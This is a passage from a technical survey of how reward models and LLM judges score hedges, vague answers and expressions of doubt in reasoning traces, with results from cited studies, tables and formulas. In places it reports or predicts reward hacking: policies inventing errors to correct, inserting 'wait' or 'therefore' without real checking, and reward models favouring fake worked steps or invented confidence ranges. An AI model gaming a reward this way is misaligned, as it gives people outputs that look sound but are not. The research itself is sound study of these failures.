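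They started with pairs of answers that people had already ranked. A language model rewrote the better answer to weaken or remove its confident wording and rewrote the worse answer to sound more confident. A stronger model then checked that the better answer was still better, which left 351 of the 500 pairs. The main measure is the share of initially correct judgments that become incorrect after the rewriting. This comes closer to testing for conflation than plain accuracy does, because it counts only pairs that the judge ranked correctly before the rewriting.

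| System | Type | Correct on original pairs (%) | Correct judgments reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prompted judge | 87.2 | 5.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompted judge | 88.3 | 11.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Prompted judge | 67.5 | 35.3 |
| Prometheus 7B | Judge fine-tuned for grading | 64.1 | 68.4 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | Reward model | 86.0 | 6.3 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | Reward model | 85.2 | 7.0 |
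| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | Reward model | 84.1 | 20.7 |

A system's first judgment can be correct by chance. A judge that guessed at random each time would reverse half of its correct judgments without any bias. Prometheus reversed more than half, so guessing alone can't explain its result, but some of GPT-3.5-Turbo's reversals may be noise.

Rewriting also changes small details that can raise or lower a score. Across all the biases tested on reward models, the Llama-based Skywork model changed 288 judgments from correct to incorrect and 243 from incorrect to correct. The difference isn't statistically significant at the 5% level, so the model's 6.3% may reflect little real bias.

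That figure is surprisingly low, given that hedging the right answer reversed at least 37% of the same model's correct rankings in tests by Fein and colleagues. It reversed at least 30% for the Qwen-based Skywork model and the Allen Institute model.

The two tests probably measure different things. Removing confident wording from an answer can leave a plain statement rather than a hedged one. JudgeBiasBench gives an example that compares "0.9 is greater than 0.11" with a false statement that begins "Undoubtedly". The low figures therefore suggest that boosters have little effect on the Skywork models' scores, but not that the models score hedges fairly. This fits the OpenAssistant results, in which statements with boosters scored no higher than plain ones.

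The longer answers in JudgeBiasBench also give a reward model more evidence besides tone. In the pairs used for all the biases, the Llama-based Skywork model scored the better answer an average of 9.2 points higher, so a considerable penalty could leave the ranking unchanged.

The benchmark and *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a method for editing reward models, both classify confidence as a superficial attribute, along with features such as length. This is reasonable when the content is enough to determine which answer is better. Otherwise, confidence can be evidence of which answer is better, and a reward model that ignored it completely would rank answers less accurately.

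### Uncertainty that raises the score

Some expressions of uncertainty appear to raise the scores that reward models give. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to explain why a reward model scores one answer above another. The language model proposes behaviours that might account for the difference, such as "directly answers the question before providing additional context", and the researchers test each proposal by editing the answers.

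They add the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its reward, and remove it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its reward. The edits are meant to leave everything else alone. If $y^L$ and $y^H$ are the lower- and higher-scoring answers and $m$ is the behaviour, a proposal passes when

$$r(y^L_{+m}) - r(y^L) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad r(y^H_{-m}) - r(y^H) < 0.$$

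In one example, a Skywork reward model scored two answers to a user who asked why cattle can fly. The lower-scoring answer began with a description of cattle, and adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raised its reward from 0.3 to 3.0. Removing the direct opening from the higher-scoring answer lowered its reward from 7.1 to 5.8. These scores show that a direct answer can gain points even when no hedge is involved.

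He and colleagues then looked for behaviours that a reward model might be rewarding without good reason. They sampled 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, an open reward model, and kept a behaviour only if it passed both edits and the reward model had ranked the two answers differently from people. Another language model grouped and filtered the results, leaving six behaviours. One is "credibility through quantified uncertainty", which they describe as adding precise ranges or caveats that make an answer seem better calibrated.

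In their example, a model has an expected accuracy of about 70%, varying by about two percentage points between runs, and a user asks what performance to expect. The plain answer is "You can expect around 70% accuracy." The altered answer adds roughly 80–90% confidence that performance will stay close to this estimate. Nothing in the question supports that range, and "close" is undefined. A more useful answer would have mentioned the two-point variation, which the user had supplied.

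If RM-Mistral-7B rewards such additions, it is mistaking expressed uncertainty for good reasoning, which is the opposite of the error a reward model makes when it penalizes uncertainty as a sign of bad reasoning. The same list of six includes "assertive decisiveness", meaning stronger or more definitive wording than the content warrants. A simple preference for certainty or for doubt can't explain both entries. The reward model may respond to anything that makes an answer sound expert, such as a firm recommendation or a percentage.

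He and colleagues found a more favourable pattern when they summarized explanations from 100 other pairs. RM-Mistral-7B seemed to favour answers that point out missing information, false premises or limits in the evidence before giving a definite conclusion. It also sometimes favoured answers with an explicit confidence statement. Pointing out a false premise is good reasoning, so an answer that does this may deserve a higher score.

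This evidence is only suggestive. The samples were small, and the researchers don't report how many points each kind of uncertainty added. They also don't say that the explanations behind the 100-pair summary had to pass the two edits. When they tested explanations for RM-Mistral-7B this way, only 43% to 45% passed both.

Passing both edits doesn't show that the reward model understands the reasoning. In another example, RM-Mistral-7B scored two wrong answers to $2v - 24 + 26 = 0$, whose solution is $v=-1$. One answer gave 24 after two steps, the first of them invalid, and scored 4.8. The other gave 4 with "Confidence: 95%" and scored 2.4. Adding a step-by-step explanation to the second answer raised its score by 1.3, and removing the steps from the first lowered its score by 3.6. The reward model rewarded the appearance of a worked solution.

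### Vagueness is a different fault

An answer can be noncommittal without containing any hedges. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) defines vagueness as making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. In its example, the vague answer is that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being". These claims are unhedged but contain little information. The specific answer is that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes.

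Hedging makes a claim sound less certain, while vagueness makes it less specific. In the shop example from the first section, "Perhaps sales fell because the council closed the road" is hedged but specific, and new sales figures could disprove it. "A range of local factors affected sales" is unhedged but vague, and almost nothing could disprove it.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models on 100 questions, most of them about research on language processing. They used GPT-4o to rewrite each answer as a vague, broad overview, then to rewrite the overview as a more specific answer of similar length. Because both versions were rewritten, traces of rewriting were less likely to explain the difference in score. The reward models scored the vague version higher about 61% of the time. On more than half of the pairs, their choice differed from the majority view of three expert annotators,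 who were co-authors of the paper.

The reward models may have preferred the vague answers partly for their breadth or layout. The rewriting instructions were to make the text sound comprehensive and cover more aspects of the topic, and the published example of a vague answer is divided into short labelled points. In a separate test, the same reward models strongly favoured structured answers. Even if breadth or layout explains part of the preference, a reader would still get the less informative answer.

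The reward models' preference for vague answers was fairly easy to reduce. Further training on 1,000 pairs in which the rejected answer was deliberately vague lowered the share of vague answers that scored higher by about 30 percentage points.

A reward model that penalizes hedging and prefers vague answers gives a policy an incentive to be vague when it is unsure. If a shop owner asks why sales fell, the policy could get a higher reward for "a range of local factors" than for "perhaps the road closure". The vague answer would sound confident and rarely be wrong, but it would omit the one explanation worth checking. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested how reward models score vague answers, but not whether policies learn to substitute them for hedged ones.

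### Which hedges lose credit and which gain it

General statements of doubt, such as "I'm not entirely sure, but", lower scores more consistently than other hedges do, for right and wrong answers alike. Most judges in EMBER gave lower marks to answers containing them, even when a reference answer was available. This is the strongest evidence that graders conflate hedging with reasoning quality, although it comes mainly from short answers and, for LLM judges, from older models.

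Reward models seem more likely to reward uncertainty when it adds something specific, such as a missing fact, a false premise or a numerical range. A bare "I'm not sure" gives the reader no information about the subject, while these additions appear to give some. A reward model could learn this difference without evaluating any reasoning, by giving higher scores to text that looks informative. That would also explain why reward models gave credit for an invented confidence range, the steps of a wrong maths solution and broad, empty overviews.

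To find out whether a reward model judges the reasoning behind a hedge, researchers would need to change how much doubt the evidence warrants. In the shop example, one prompt could include only the fall in sales after the road closed. Another could add that sales recovered each time the road reopened and fell each time it closed. The answer would name the closure as the cause in both cases, once with "perhaps" and once without. The relevant quantity is the difference between the two hedging weights:

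$$D = \bigl[r_{\text{hedged}} - r_{\text{plain}}\bigr]_{\text{weak evidence}} - \bigl[r_{\text{hedged}} - r_{\text{plain}}\bigr]_{\text{strong evidence}}.$$

$D$ is zero if a reward model penalizes or rewards "perhaps" by the same amount whether or not the evidence warrants it. Only a positive $D$ would show that the model scores the hedge more favorably when the evidence warrants it.

None of the tests above measures $D$. The closest is Fein and colleagues' comparison between questions that a reward model ranks correctly and those it doesn't, but that split is only a rough proxy for the strength of the evidence. The Allen Institute model's results on factual questions suggest that $D$ could be positive for some reward models, but the maths results don't.

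## Expressions of doubt inside reasoning traces

Doubt expressed in a reasoning trace can lead the model to change its answer, whereas a hedge in the final answer can help the reader decide how far to rely on it but usually comes too late to change it. A language model produces each token from the text before it, so after "Wait, is that correct?" the next words are likely to be a check. If the check finds a mistake, the model can still reach a different answer. A reward that discourages doubt in traces could therefore make answers worse.

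When a model doubts a correct step in its reasoning trace, the needless check uses some extra tokens but does no other harm unless it leads the model to abandon that step.

### Why it might matter to write doubt down

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, use the term epistemic verbalization for language in which a model makes its uncertainty about its own reasoning explicit, so that later steps can build on it. "Wait" often accompanies such language, but a model can also express doubt in other words or write "wait" without checking anything.

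Kim and colleagues contrast expressions of doubt with procedural steps, such as calculations and substitutions. Procedural steps can expose a mistake when they produce something impossible, like a negative angle. Kim and colleagues call a correction that follows such a signal reactive. Many mistakes give no signal, though. If a model misreads "at most five" as "exactly five" and then counts correctly, no later step will expose the mistake. Finding it takes a proactive correction, in which the model rechecks an earlier step without such a signal.

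To see how common each kind is, they looked for traces that started down a wrong path, changed course and ended with the right answer. Each of six standard models produced fewer than 50 such traces in 4,800 attempts at maths problems, and nearly all of those corrections were reactive. Four models trained for reasoning produced between 622 and 755 each, and 22% to 35% of their corrections were proactive.

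Their theoretical argument uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one answer has all the probability. Let $Y$ be the answer and $s_t$ the problem together with the first $t$ tokens of the trace, so that $H(Y\mid s_t)$ is the uncertainty that remains. The argument has four steps:

1. A model may have internal signs that its reasoning has gone wrong. Later tokens depend on the text, so these signs have no effect until the model writes them down.
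2. After an unnoticed mistake, procedural steps provide useful information about the answer only if an error becomes visible, which may never happen.
3. As long as the uncertainty is above some threshold $\eta$, each expression of doubt lowers it by at least $\delta$.
4. If the model expresses doubt with a probability of at least $\rho$ at every step, the uncertainty falls by at least $\rho\delta$ per step on average.

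Starting from an uncertainty of $H_0$, the expected number of steps needed to reach the threshold is therefore at most

$$\frac{H_0-\eta}{\rho\,\delta}.$$

Suppose the uncertainty starts at 2 bits and the threshold is 0.5 bits. If 2% of tokens express doubt and each lowers the uncertainty by 0.25 bits, the model needs at most 300 tokens on average to reach the threshold. Halving the frequency of doubt doubles this limit, so in theory even occasional doubt is enough to get there.

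The proof depends mainly on its third step, which is an assumption. It also assumes that uncertainty never rises from one token to the next. If $H$ describes the model's own beliefs, zero entropy means only that the model assigns all probability to one answer, which may be wrong.

A model's doubt can affect its later words even if it is never written down. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the computation for each new token also draws on internal states from earlier positions. Writing the doubt down may still help, because in the text that models learn from, a phrase like "let me double-check" usually comes before an actual check, so producing the phrase makes a check more likely. This is enough to explain the experiments without assuming that doubt must be written down to have an effect.

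### Adding doubt to failed traces

Kim and colleagues tested whether expressing doubt could turn failed attempts by Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base into correct ones on three sets of maths problems. They cut each trace off after 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of its length and had the model continue from there. In some runs they first inserted a short phrase, such as "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right", which didn't identify the mistake. With such a phrase, about 15% of the failed attempts reached the correct answer.

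Some of these attempts would have succeeded without an inserted phrase, because continuing from an early point gives the model another chance. The phrase's effect is clearest at the 90% mark, where almost no attempts recovered without it. But the experiment did not test a neutral phrase such as "Okay, let's continue", so some of the benefit may come from the interruption itself.

The researchers also inserted doubt only into failed attempts, so they couldn't measure how often doubt would spoil a correct one. That matters because most doubts are misplaced. They had GPT-5 examine 320 traces in which reasoning models expressed doubt without a visible error. On average, only 24% of these doubts came when the reasoning was on a wrong path. The figure ranged from 16% for Qwen3-14B to 37% for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its traces).

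Let $f$ be the probability that doubt on a wrong path leads to the right answer, and $g$ the probability that doubt on a right path leads to a wrong one. At the average rate, doubt improves accuracy when

$$0.24f > 0.76g,$$

which means that $f$ has to be more than about three times $g$. This is plausible in maths, where a model can often confirm a correct step by repeating the calculation, but the experiment doesn't measure $g$.

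### Removing doubt from traces

In the reverse experiment, Kim and colleagues blocked nine words, including "wait", "maybe" and "check", while two larger distilled models solved problems. Accuracy dropped by around 10%. The models sometimes wrote "hold on" or "it's possible that" instead, so the test may understate the importance of doubt.

To remove the habit more thoroughly, the researchers told each model to reason without expressing doubt, collected 800 of its correct solutions and fine-tuned it on them. They then tested the fine-tuned models on AIME24, the 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

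| Model | Problems solved before (of 30) | Problems solved after (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 24 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 15 | 9 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 5 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 2 |

All five models got worse, but the sizes of the drops are uncertain. With only 30 problems and one scored attempt at each, a few lucky or unlucky answers can change a score a lot. The 32B model's starting score is the best of three results, which ranged from 15 to 24 problems solved depending on how the researchers sampled its answers. Fine-tuning a model on 800 of its own solutions might also do some harm even when those solutions express a normal amount of doubt.

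A companion study, *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* by Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), includes the comparison needed to check this. The researchers fine-tuned the 7B distilled model on two sets of 800 correct solutions. The model had written one set normally and the other with a correct solution already in the prompt, which made its reasoning much more direct. In a test on 100 difficult problems, adding the solution to the prompt reduced the average number of doubt markers per response from 182.5 to 8.8 and the average length from 13,054 tokens to 1,873. Doubt markers thus became rarer even relative to length, falling from about 14 per 1,000 tokens to about 5.

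| Version of the model | AIME24 (%) | AIME25 (%) | AMC23 (%) | MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Fine-tuned on normal solutions | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Fine-tuned on low-doubt solutions | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

Fine-tuning on normal solutions left accuracy almost unchanged, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the drop. The missing doubt may not fully explain it either, because the low-doubt solutions were only about a sixth as long as the normal ones and also left out much of the exploration that leads to an answer. A model trained to imitate them learns to write as if it had already seen the solution.

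### Self-distillation as a hidden penalty on doubt

Training can suppress doubt even when nobody has chosen to penalize it. In on-policy self-distillation, the same model serves as both student and teacher. The student attempts a problem, and the teacher, whose prompt also contains the correct solution, assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at every point in that attempt. Training then moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

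Because the teacher has the solution in its prompt, it is unlikely to produce words like "wait" or "maybe". Kim and colleagues found that the teacher's and student's probabilities differed at words that mark doubt by 1.9 to 6.8 times the average amount. Training therefore puts especially strong pressure on the student's use of these words, although its stated aim is to bring the student closer to correct reasoning.

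The researchers compared a self-distillation method called SDPO with GRPO, which they rewarded only for correct answers. Both used about 14,000 maths problems, and the effects depended on the starting model:

- **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.** SDPO with full solutions reduced accuracy by about 40% on AIME24 and 15% on AMC23, an easier competition. GRPO raised the AIME24 score from 54.7% to 56.0% and slightly increased the number of doubt markers.
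- **Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode on.** SDPO lowered accuracy on both competitions, especially with full solutions. GRPO also reduced doubt, though less sharply, and accuracy stayed roughly the same.
- **Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off.** This version expressed much less doubt to begin with. Its AIME24 score slipped from 25% to 23% under SDPO.

The second case shows that a model can express less doubt without becoming less accurate. Qwen3-8B in thinking mode was apparently expressing more doubt than it needed to.

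SDPO changes more than the wording. It also reduced the distilled model's average uncertainty about its next token, from 0.378 to 0.248. To isolate the role of doubt, Kim and colleagues trained the same model with GRPO and changed only the treatment of ten words. If $A_t$ is the usual advantage of a token, they replaced it at each of these words with

$$\tilde A_t = \min(A_t, -0.5).$$

The penalty made every "wait" or "maybe" less likely, even in traces that reached the right answer. The model's traces became shorter and its accuracy was lower than with ordinary GRPO, though the loss was smaller than under SDPO. This is the most direct evidence that suppressing doubt during reinforcement learning can harm reasoning. However, the ten penalized words included "check" and "alternatively", which often introduce a verification or a new approach, so the penalty also discouraged some useful actions.

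In other tests, Hübotter and colleagues, who developed SDPO, reported that it was more accurate than GRPO on chemistry and other science questions, tool use and programming, with shorter answers and fewer expressions of doubt. Kim and colleagues point out that these tests covered a narrower range of problems. The chemistry questions came in six types, and the programming benchmark used the same 131 problems for training and testing, with some test cases held back.

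They tested this explanation by training Qwen3-8B on between 1 and 512 maths problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly scored high on the training set, using responses up to eight times shorter. At 512, it began to fall behind GRPO. SDPO harmed performance on unfamiliar problems more when the training set was smaller. A direct style seems to be enough for a type of problem the model has practised many times, while expressions of doubt are more useful when the problem is new.

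### When doubt rises and accuracy falls

Arib, Akter and colleagues (2026), in *Teach Yourself Where to Look*, found that self-distillation can also increase doubt. After they trained Qwen3-4B with a standard version of the method, its responses contained 70.9% more doubt markers. Its average accuracy on four sets of competition problems fell from 46.8% to 42.4%.

They then trained the student to match the teacher's attention, meaning how strongly each step draws on different parts of the earlier text, as well as its token probabilities. With this second target, doubt markers rose by only 4.4% and accuracy increased to 50.8%.

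The rise in doubt under the standard method may seem to contradict the SDPO results, but it could be because Arib and colleagues turned thinking mode on for the teacher and off for the student. When Kim and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, it produced many more expressions of doubt with thinking mode on. The teacher may therefore have passed on a more hesitant style, even though it had the solution.

Under both methods, wrong answers contained more doubt markers than right ones. The figures are markers per 1,000 tokens:

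| Training method | Correct responses | Incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
| Standard self-distillation | 16.4 | 20.3 |
| With attention training | 12.1 | 13.7 |

"Wait" appeared 7.42 times per 1,000 tokens after standard self-distillation and 3.58 times after attention training, while "check" rose from 0.46 to 1.21. The attention-trained model, which was more accurate, thus expressed doubt less often overall but used the word most closely tied to verification more often.

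Extra doubt may also have lowered accuracy because a model that keeps reconsidering its work can run out of tokens before it answers. The standard method made responses much longer, and the main test cut them off at about 16,000 tokens. When Arib and colleagues allowed 38,000 tokens, the accuracy gap between the methods narrowed from 8.4 to 5.8 points.

### How doubt can help and still predict failure

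Doubt can improve a model's chances on each problem and still be more common in wrong answers, because hard problems produce both doubt and errors. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at easy problems and 100 at hard ones:

| Problems | Correct with doubt | Correct without doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Hard | 28 of 80 (35%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| All | 47 of 100 (47%) | 76 of 100 (76%) |

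Traces that contain doubt are right more often on both kinds of problem but much less often overall, because most of them are attempts at hard problems. If doubt causes the differences within each row, a model that stopped expressing it would get 110 answers right instead of 123.

There is good evidence that harder problems cause models to express more doubt. Kim and colleagues found more doubt markers on harder problem sets and in weaker models. On AIME24, a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters used "wait" 75% more often than one with 14 billion, and "perhaps" 235% more often. Part of the increase on harder problems is due to length, since those problems also lead to longer traces.

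Arib and colleagues compared right and wrong answers across problems from four competitions, so differences in difficulty could explain some or all of the difference in doubt. Comparing attempts at the same problem would remove this effect, but a trace that has already gone wrong may still contain more doubt because the results look odd, in which case the error would be causing the doubt. Experiments that add or remove doubt avoid both problems, so they are better evidence of its effect than any count of markers.

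The same confusion could affect a reward model that scores traces. If it learns to predict whether individual traces are correct, it may give lower scores to traces containing "wait" just because the word is common on hard problems. Training on pairs of attempts at the same problem prevents this mistake, since the problem's difficulty is the same for both. But the reward model could still learn to penalize doubt that appeared because an attempt was already failing.

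A reward based only on the final answer doesn't directly reward or penalize doubt. GRPO with such a reward increased doubt in the distilled DeepSeek model and reduced it in Qwen3-8B's thinking mode, without lowering either model's accuracy. The amount of doubt that is useful evidently differs between models, and a fixed bonus or penalty for doubt would have pushed one of these two in the wrong direction.

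### When the reward follows the wording

Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, trained models to find the best explanation for a set of observations, as a doctor does when making a diagnosis. Their reward averaged three scores: whether the final answer was correct, how many of the observations the trace accounted for, and whether its reasoning went from the evidence toward an explanation. An LLM judge assigned the last two scores.

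The researchers also considered rewarding expressions of uncertainty, but rejected the idea because a policy could raise its score by hedging excessively. They rejected a reward for backtracking because a policy could make up errors in order to correct them. They did not train a model with either reward, so both problems are predictions.

To count uncertainty markers, the researchers had a different LLM judge list every hedging word or phrase in each trace, then averaged the totals over ten sets of problems. For the 7B distilled model, the average was 0.87 markers per trace before training, 0.92 after GRPO that rewarded only correct answers, and 1.37 after training with the full reward. Accuracy also rose most with the full reward, by 7.3 points on average, compared with 3.8 points when only correct answers were rewarded.

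Expressions of uncertainty increased by more than half, although no part of the reward referred to them. A trace that weighs several explanations has more use for phrases like "might" or "less likely". It may also be longer, and the count doesn't adjust for length.

The count also measures something slightly different from the counts in the maths studies. The judge's instructions included words such as "roughly", "often" and "typically", which can describe the world accurately without expressing doubt about the reasoning. The same 7B model averaged 182.5 doubt markers on difficult maths problems in the self-distillation study, more than 200 times the figure here. The word lists, problems and trace lengths all differed, so absolute counts from separate studies are weak evidence about which training method produces more doubt.

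Rewarding wording directly invites reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without doing what the score was meant to encourage. Researchers working with knowledge graphs reported this problem in January 2026 after they rewarded words such as "first" and "therefore". These words often appear in orderly arguments, but a policy can add them to a bad argument just as easily.

On problems where every attempt is wrong, standard GRPO would magnify even a tiny bonus for "wait", just as it magnifies a tiny penalty on hedging. The policy would learn to write "wait" more often, whether or not it then checks its work. Without the check, the trace would get longer and the answer would still be wrong.

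## Changing the weight that hedging carries in the reward

Developers can change how much a hedge lowers the reward by editing the reward model so that hedged wording moves the score less, or by adding a separate term that counts hedging words. Either way, a single number usually sets the strength of the change, and a modest adjustment to it can reverse which of two answers scores higher.

### The arithmetic of a smaller penalty

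As explained earlier, a hedge that shifts the hidden state by $\Delta h$ changes the score by $w^\top \Delta h$. Suppose that hedging always shifts the hidden state along the same direction $p$, a vector of length one. An edit can subtract a fraction $\alpha$ of whatever the hidden state has in that direction:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p.$$

The hedge then changes the score by

$$w^\top \Delta h' = (1-\alpha)\,w^\top \Delta h.$$

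With $\alpha = 0.5$, the hedge lowers the reward by half as much as before, and with $\alpha = 1$ it has no effect on the reward. With $\alpha = 1.5$, it raises the reward by half the size of the original penalty.

Suppose a correct answer earns one point more than a wrong one, and hedging lowers the score by two points. The table below sets the score of an unhedged wrong answer at zero. The last column applies the earlier formula for the ideal policy, with $\beta = 1$, to a model that starts by hedging half of its answers.

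| $\alpha$ | Plain correct | Hedged correct | Plain wrong | Hedged wrong | Plain answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −2 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 73% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 27% |

The hedged correct answer ties with the plain wrong one at $\alpha = 0.5$ and outscores it at any higher value. In general, if a correct answer scores $g$ points more than a wrong one and a hedge lowers the score by $c$ points, the tie occurs at $\alpha = 1 - g/c$. When $c$ is smaller than $g$, the hedge doesn't reverse the ranking even before the weight is changed. Above $\alpha = 1 + g/c$, which is 1.5 here, a hedged wrong answer outscores a plain correct one.

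Setting $\alpha$ to 1 removes the penalty completely and preserves the starting model's rate of hedging, so a model that began by hedging 90% of its answers would still hedge 90% of them. If earlier training had already eliminated most hedges, removing the penalty wouldn't bring them back. A bonus for hedging would, but in this simple case it would raise the scores of right and wrong hedged answers equally.

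Real hedges don't all shift the hidden state in the same direction. Each shift has a part along $p$ and a remainder that depends on the question and answer, and the edit leaves the effect of the remainder unchanged. This can help if hedging a wrong answer produces a different remainder from hedging a right one, because that difference has more influence on the ranking once the shared penalty is gone.

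### Removing the hedging direction

Fein and colleagues applied this correction to the five reward models whose penalties they had measured. To find $p$, they set aside 500 questions from each benchmark (1,172 from BigBench) and wrote each answer with and without "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They averaged the final hidden states of the hedged versions, subtracted the average for the plain versions, and scaled the result to length one. For hedging phrases they always used $\alpha = 1$.

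The two versions of each pair share the same question and answer, so subtracting one version's average from the other's gives the average shift that the hedge causes. Completely removing the direction of that shift makes the hedge's average effect on those examples zero, however large the penalty was, though its effect on individual examples can still be positive or negative.

The method depends on the reward model encoding hedging mostly along one direction. To check this, the researchers trained a linear classifier to tell hedged answers from plain ones using the hidden states. Its AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 1.00 across the five models. After they removed the direction the classifier used, a new classifier reached only 0.52 to 0.56, barely better than guessing. A single direction therefore captures nearly all the difference a linear method can detect. But the experiment used only one hedging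 phrase, and a model might represent "two sources disagree" along a different direction from "I'm not entirely sure".

The table shows how often the hedged answer scored higher than a plain wrong answer, before and after the correction. The percentages are simple averages over the four benchmarks.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong, before | Hedged wrong, after | Hedged correct, before | Hedged correct, after |
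|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 5 | 60 | 46 | 72 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 13 | 64 | 53 | 74 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 5 | 60 | 28 | 60 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 26 | 70 | 52 | 75 |
| DeBERTa | 34 | 46 | 40 | 49 |

After the correction, hedging a correct answer no longer made it much less likely to outscore a wrong one for the four newer models. The loss of accuracy from hedging fell from between 22.6 and 30.6 points to between −1.5 and 1.8 points. Among wrong answers, the hedged version scored higher more than half of the time in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, up from one before the correction.

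The correction sometimes went too far. The rate at which the smallest Skywork model preferred the hedged version of a wrong MMLU answer rose from 2.9% to 82.9%. A high rate is desirable here, but it could also reflect a general bonus for hedging on that benchmark. The same model preferred the hedged version of a correct answer in 37% of the cases where it had ranked the correct answer first.

The main drawback of the correction is that it often rewards needless hedging of correct answers. On questions that a Skywork model ranked correctly, the plain version of the correct answer beat the hedged version at least 91% of the time on every benchmark before the correction, but only 56% to 74% of the time afterward. Adding a pointless "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer therefore raised its score in a quarter to almost half of these cases. Under the ideal order that Fein and colleagues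 proposed, hedging should never raise a correct answer's score.

In all 20 combinations, the plain version still won more than half of the time on questions that the models ranked correctly. On questions that they ranked incorrectly, it won less than half of the time in 18 combinations, and the two exceptions were the 8-billion-parameter Skywork models on maths. This is the desired pattern, in which hedging lowers the reward when the reward model can identify the correct answer and raises it when it can't.

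The way the researchers divided the questions probably explains some of this pattern, as with the uncorrected models. DeBERTa's rankings should be mostly luck, yet the plain version still won more often in its correctly ranked group, by 19 percentage points. The difference was 20 to 26 points for the Skywork models, and only the Allen Institute model's, at 38 points, was much larger than DeBERTa's.

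### Effects on other scores

A correction is of little use if it damages the reward model's other judgments. Fein and colleagues report an average accuracy of 70.1% on RewardBench 2 both before and after their correction. Their figures for the individual models average 69.8% afterwards, but most of that small decline comes from DeBERTa, and the accuracy of the four newer models changed by no more than 0.6 points.

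The statistical test was fairly lenient, because it counted a correction as harmless if accuracy fell by less than five points. A benchmark of general answers may also contain few pairs in which hedging matters. Across all five models, the correction changed which answer a model preferred in 257 cases. In those cases, GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred answers at 3.29 out of 10 for expressed uncertainty, compared with 2.40 for the previously preferred ones. The correction therefore carries over from a fixed phrase to ordinary text, although neither group of answers expressed much doubt.

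The correction also compressed some models' scores. In one Skywork model, the average lead of chosen answers over rejected ones shrank from 20.2 points to 5.2, while accuracy changed by only 0.1 points. The direction that separated hedged from plain answers evidently contributed much of the gap between good and bad answers in general. This would make sense if the reward model conflated hedging with poor quality, representing "I'm not entirely sure" partly as a sign of a poor answer. But the direction might also mix hedging with some unrelated feature that good answers tend to have.

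Compressed scores would also weaken training if $\beta$ stayed the same, because the KL penalty would be about four times as large relative to this model's average lead. The policy would then change less in every respect, and someone comparing policies trained with and without the correction could mistake this for better hedging. They could avoid this by lowering $\beta$ in proportion. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would remove much of the difference in scale.

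### The best strength varies between models

Fein and colleagues varied $\alpha$ only for verbalized confidence. They found a direction for each of the labels low, medium and high, removed the overlap between the three directions, and subtracted them at different strengths. They then repeated their earlier test of how a reward model's accuracy correlates with the confidence labels it scores highest.

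| Reward model | Uncorrected | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

The 95% intervals extend less than 0.01 on either side of each figure. Fully removing the directions more than doubled the correlation for the Qwen-based 8B Skywork model, from 0.182 to 0.386, the highest value in the table, but reduced it by almost two-thirds for the Llama-based Skywork model. For the Llama-based model, $\alpha = 0.5$ made no measurable difference, while the Allen Institute model improved at 0.5 and got worse at 1.

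Fein and colleagues attribute this to differences in what the directions contain. If a reward model scores "confidence: high" above other labels on every answer, the directions mostly capture that bias, and removing them exposes whatever information the model has about correctness. If the model already gives higher confidence labels better scores on questions it can answer, the directions also contain useful information, which is lost when they are removed. Only the two models with the highest initial correlations did worse at full strength.

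At $\alpha = 1.5$, the correlation fell to nearly zero in all four newer models. One likely reason is that reversing a preference for high confidence creates an equally indiscriminate preference for low confidence. If a model uses the same label on almost every question, the label can hardly vary with correctness.

These results suggest that developers need to tune the strength separately for each reward model, using questions with known answers. It is unclear whether the same is true of hedging phrases. A strength slightly below 1 would leave a small penalty on hedging. This might stop needless hedges from raising the scores of correct answers, while still letting a hedged correct answer score higher than an unhedged wrong one.

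### Separate weights for separate features

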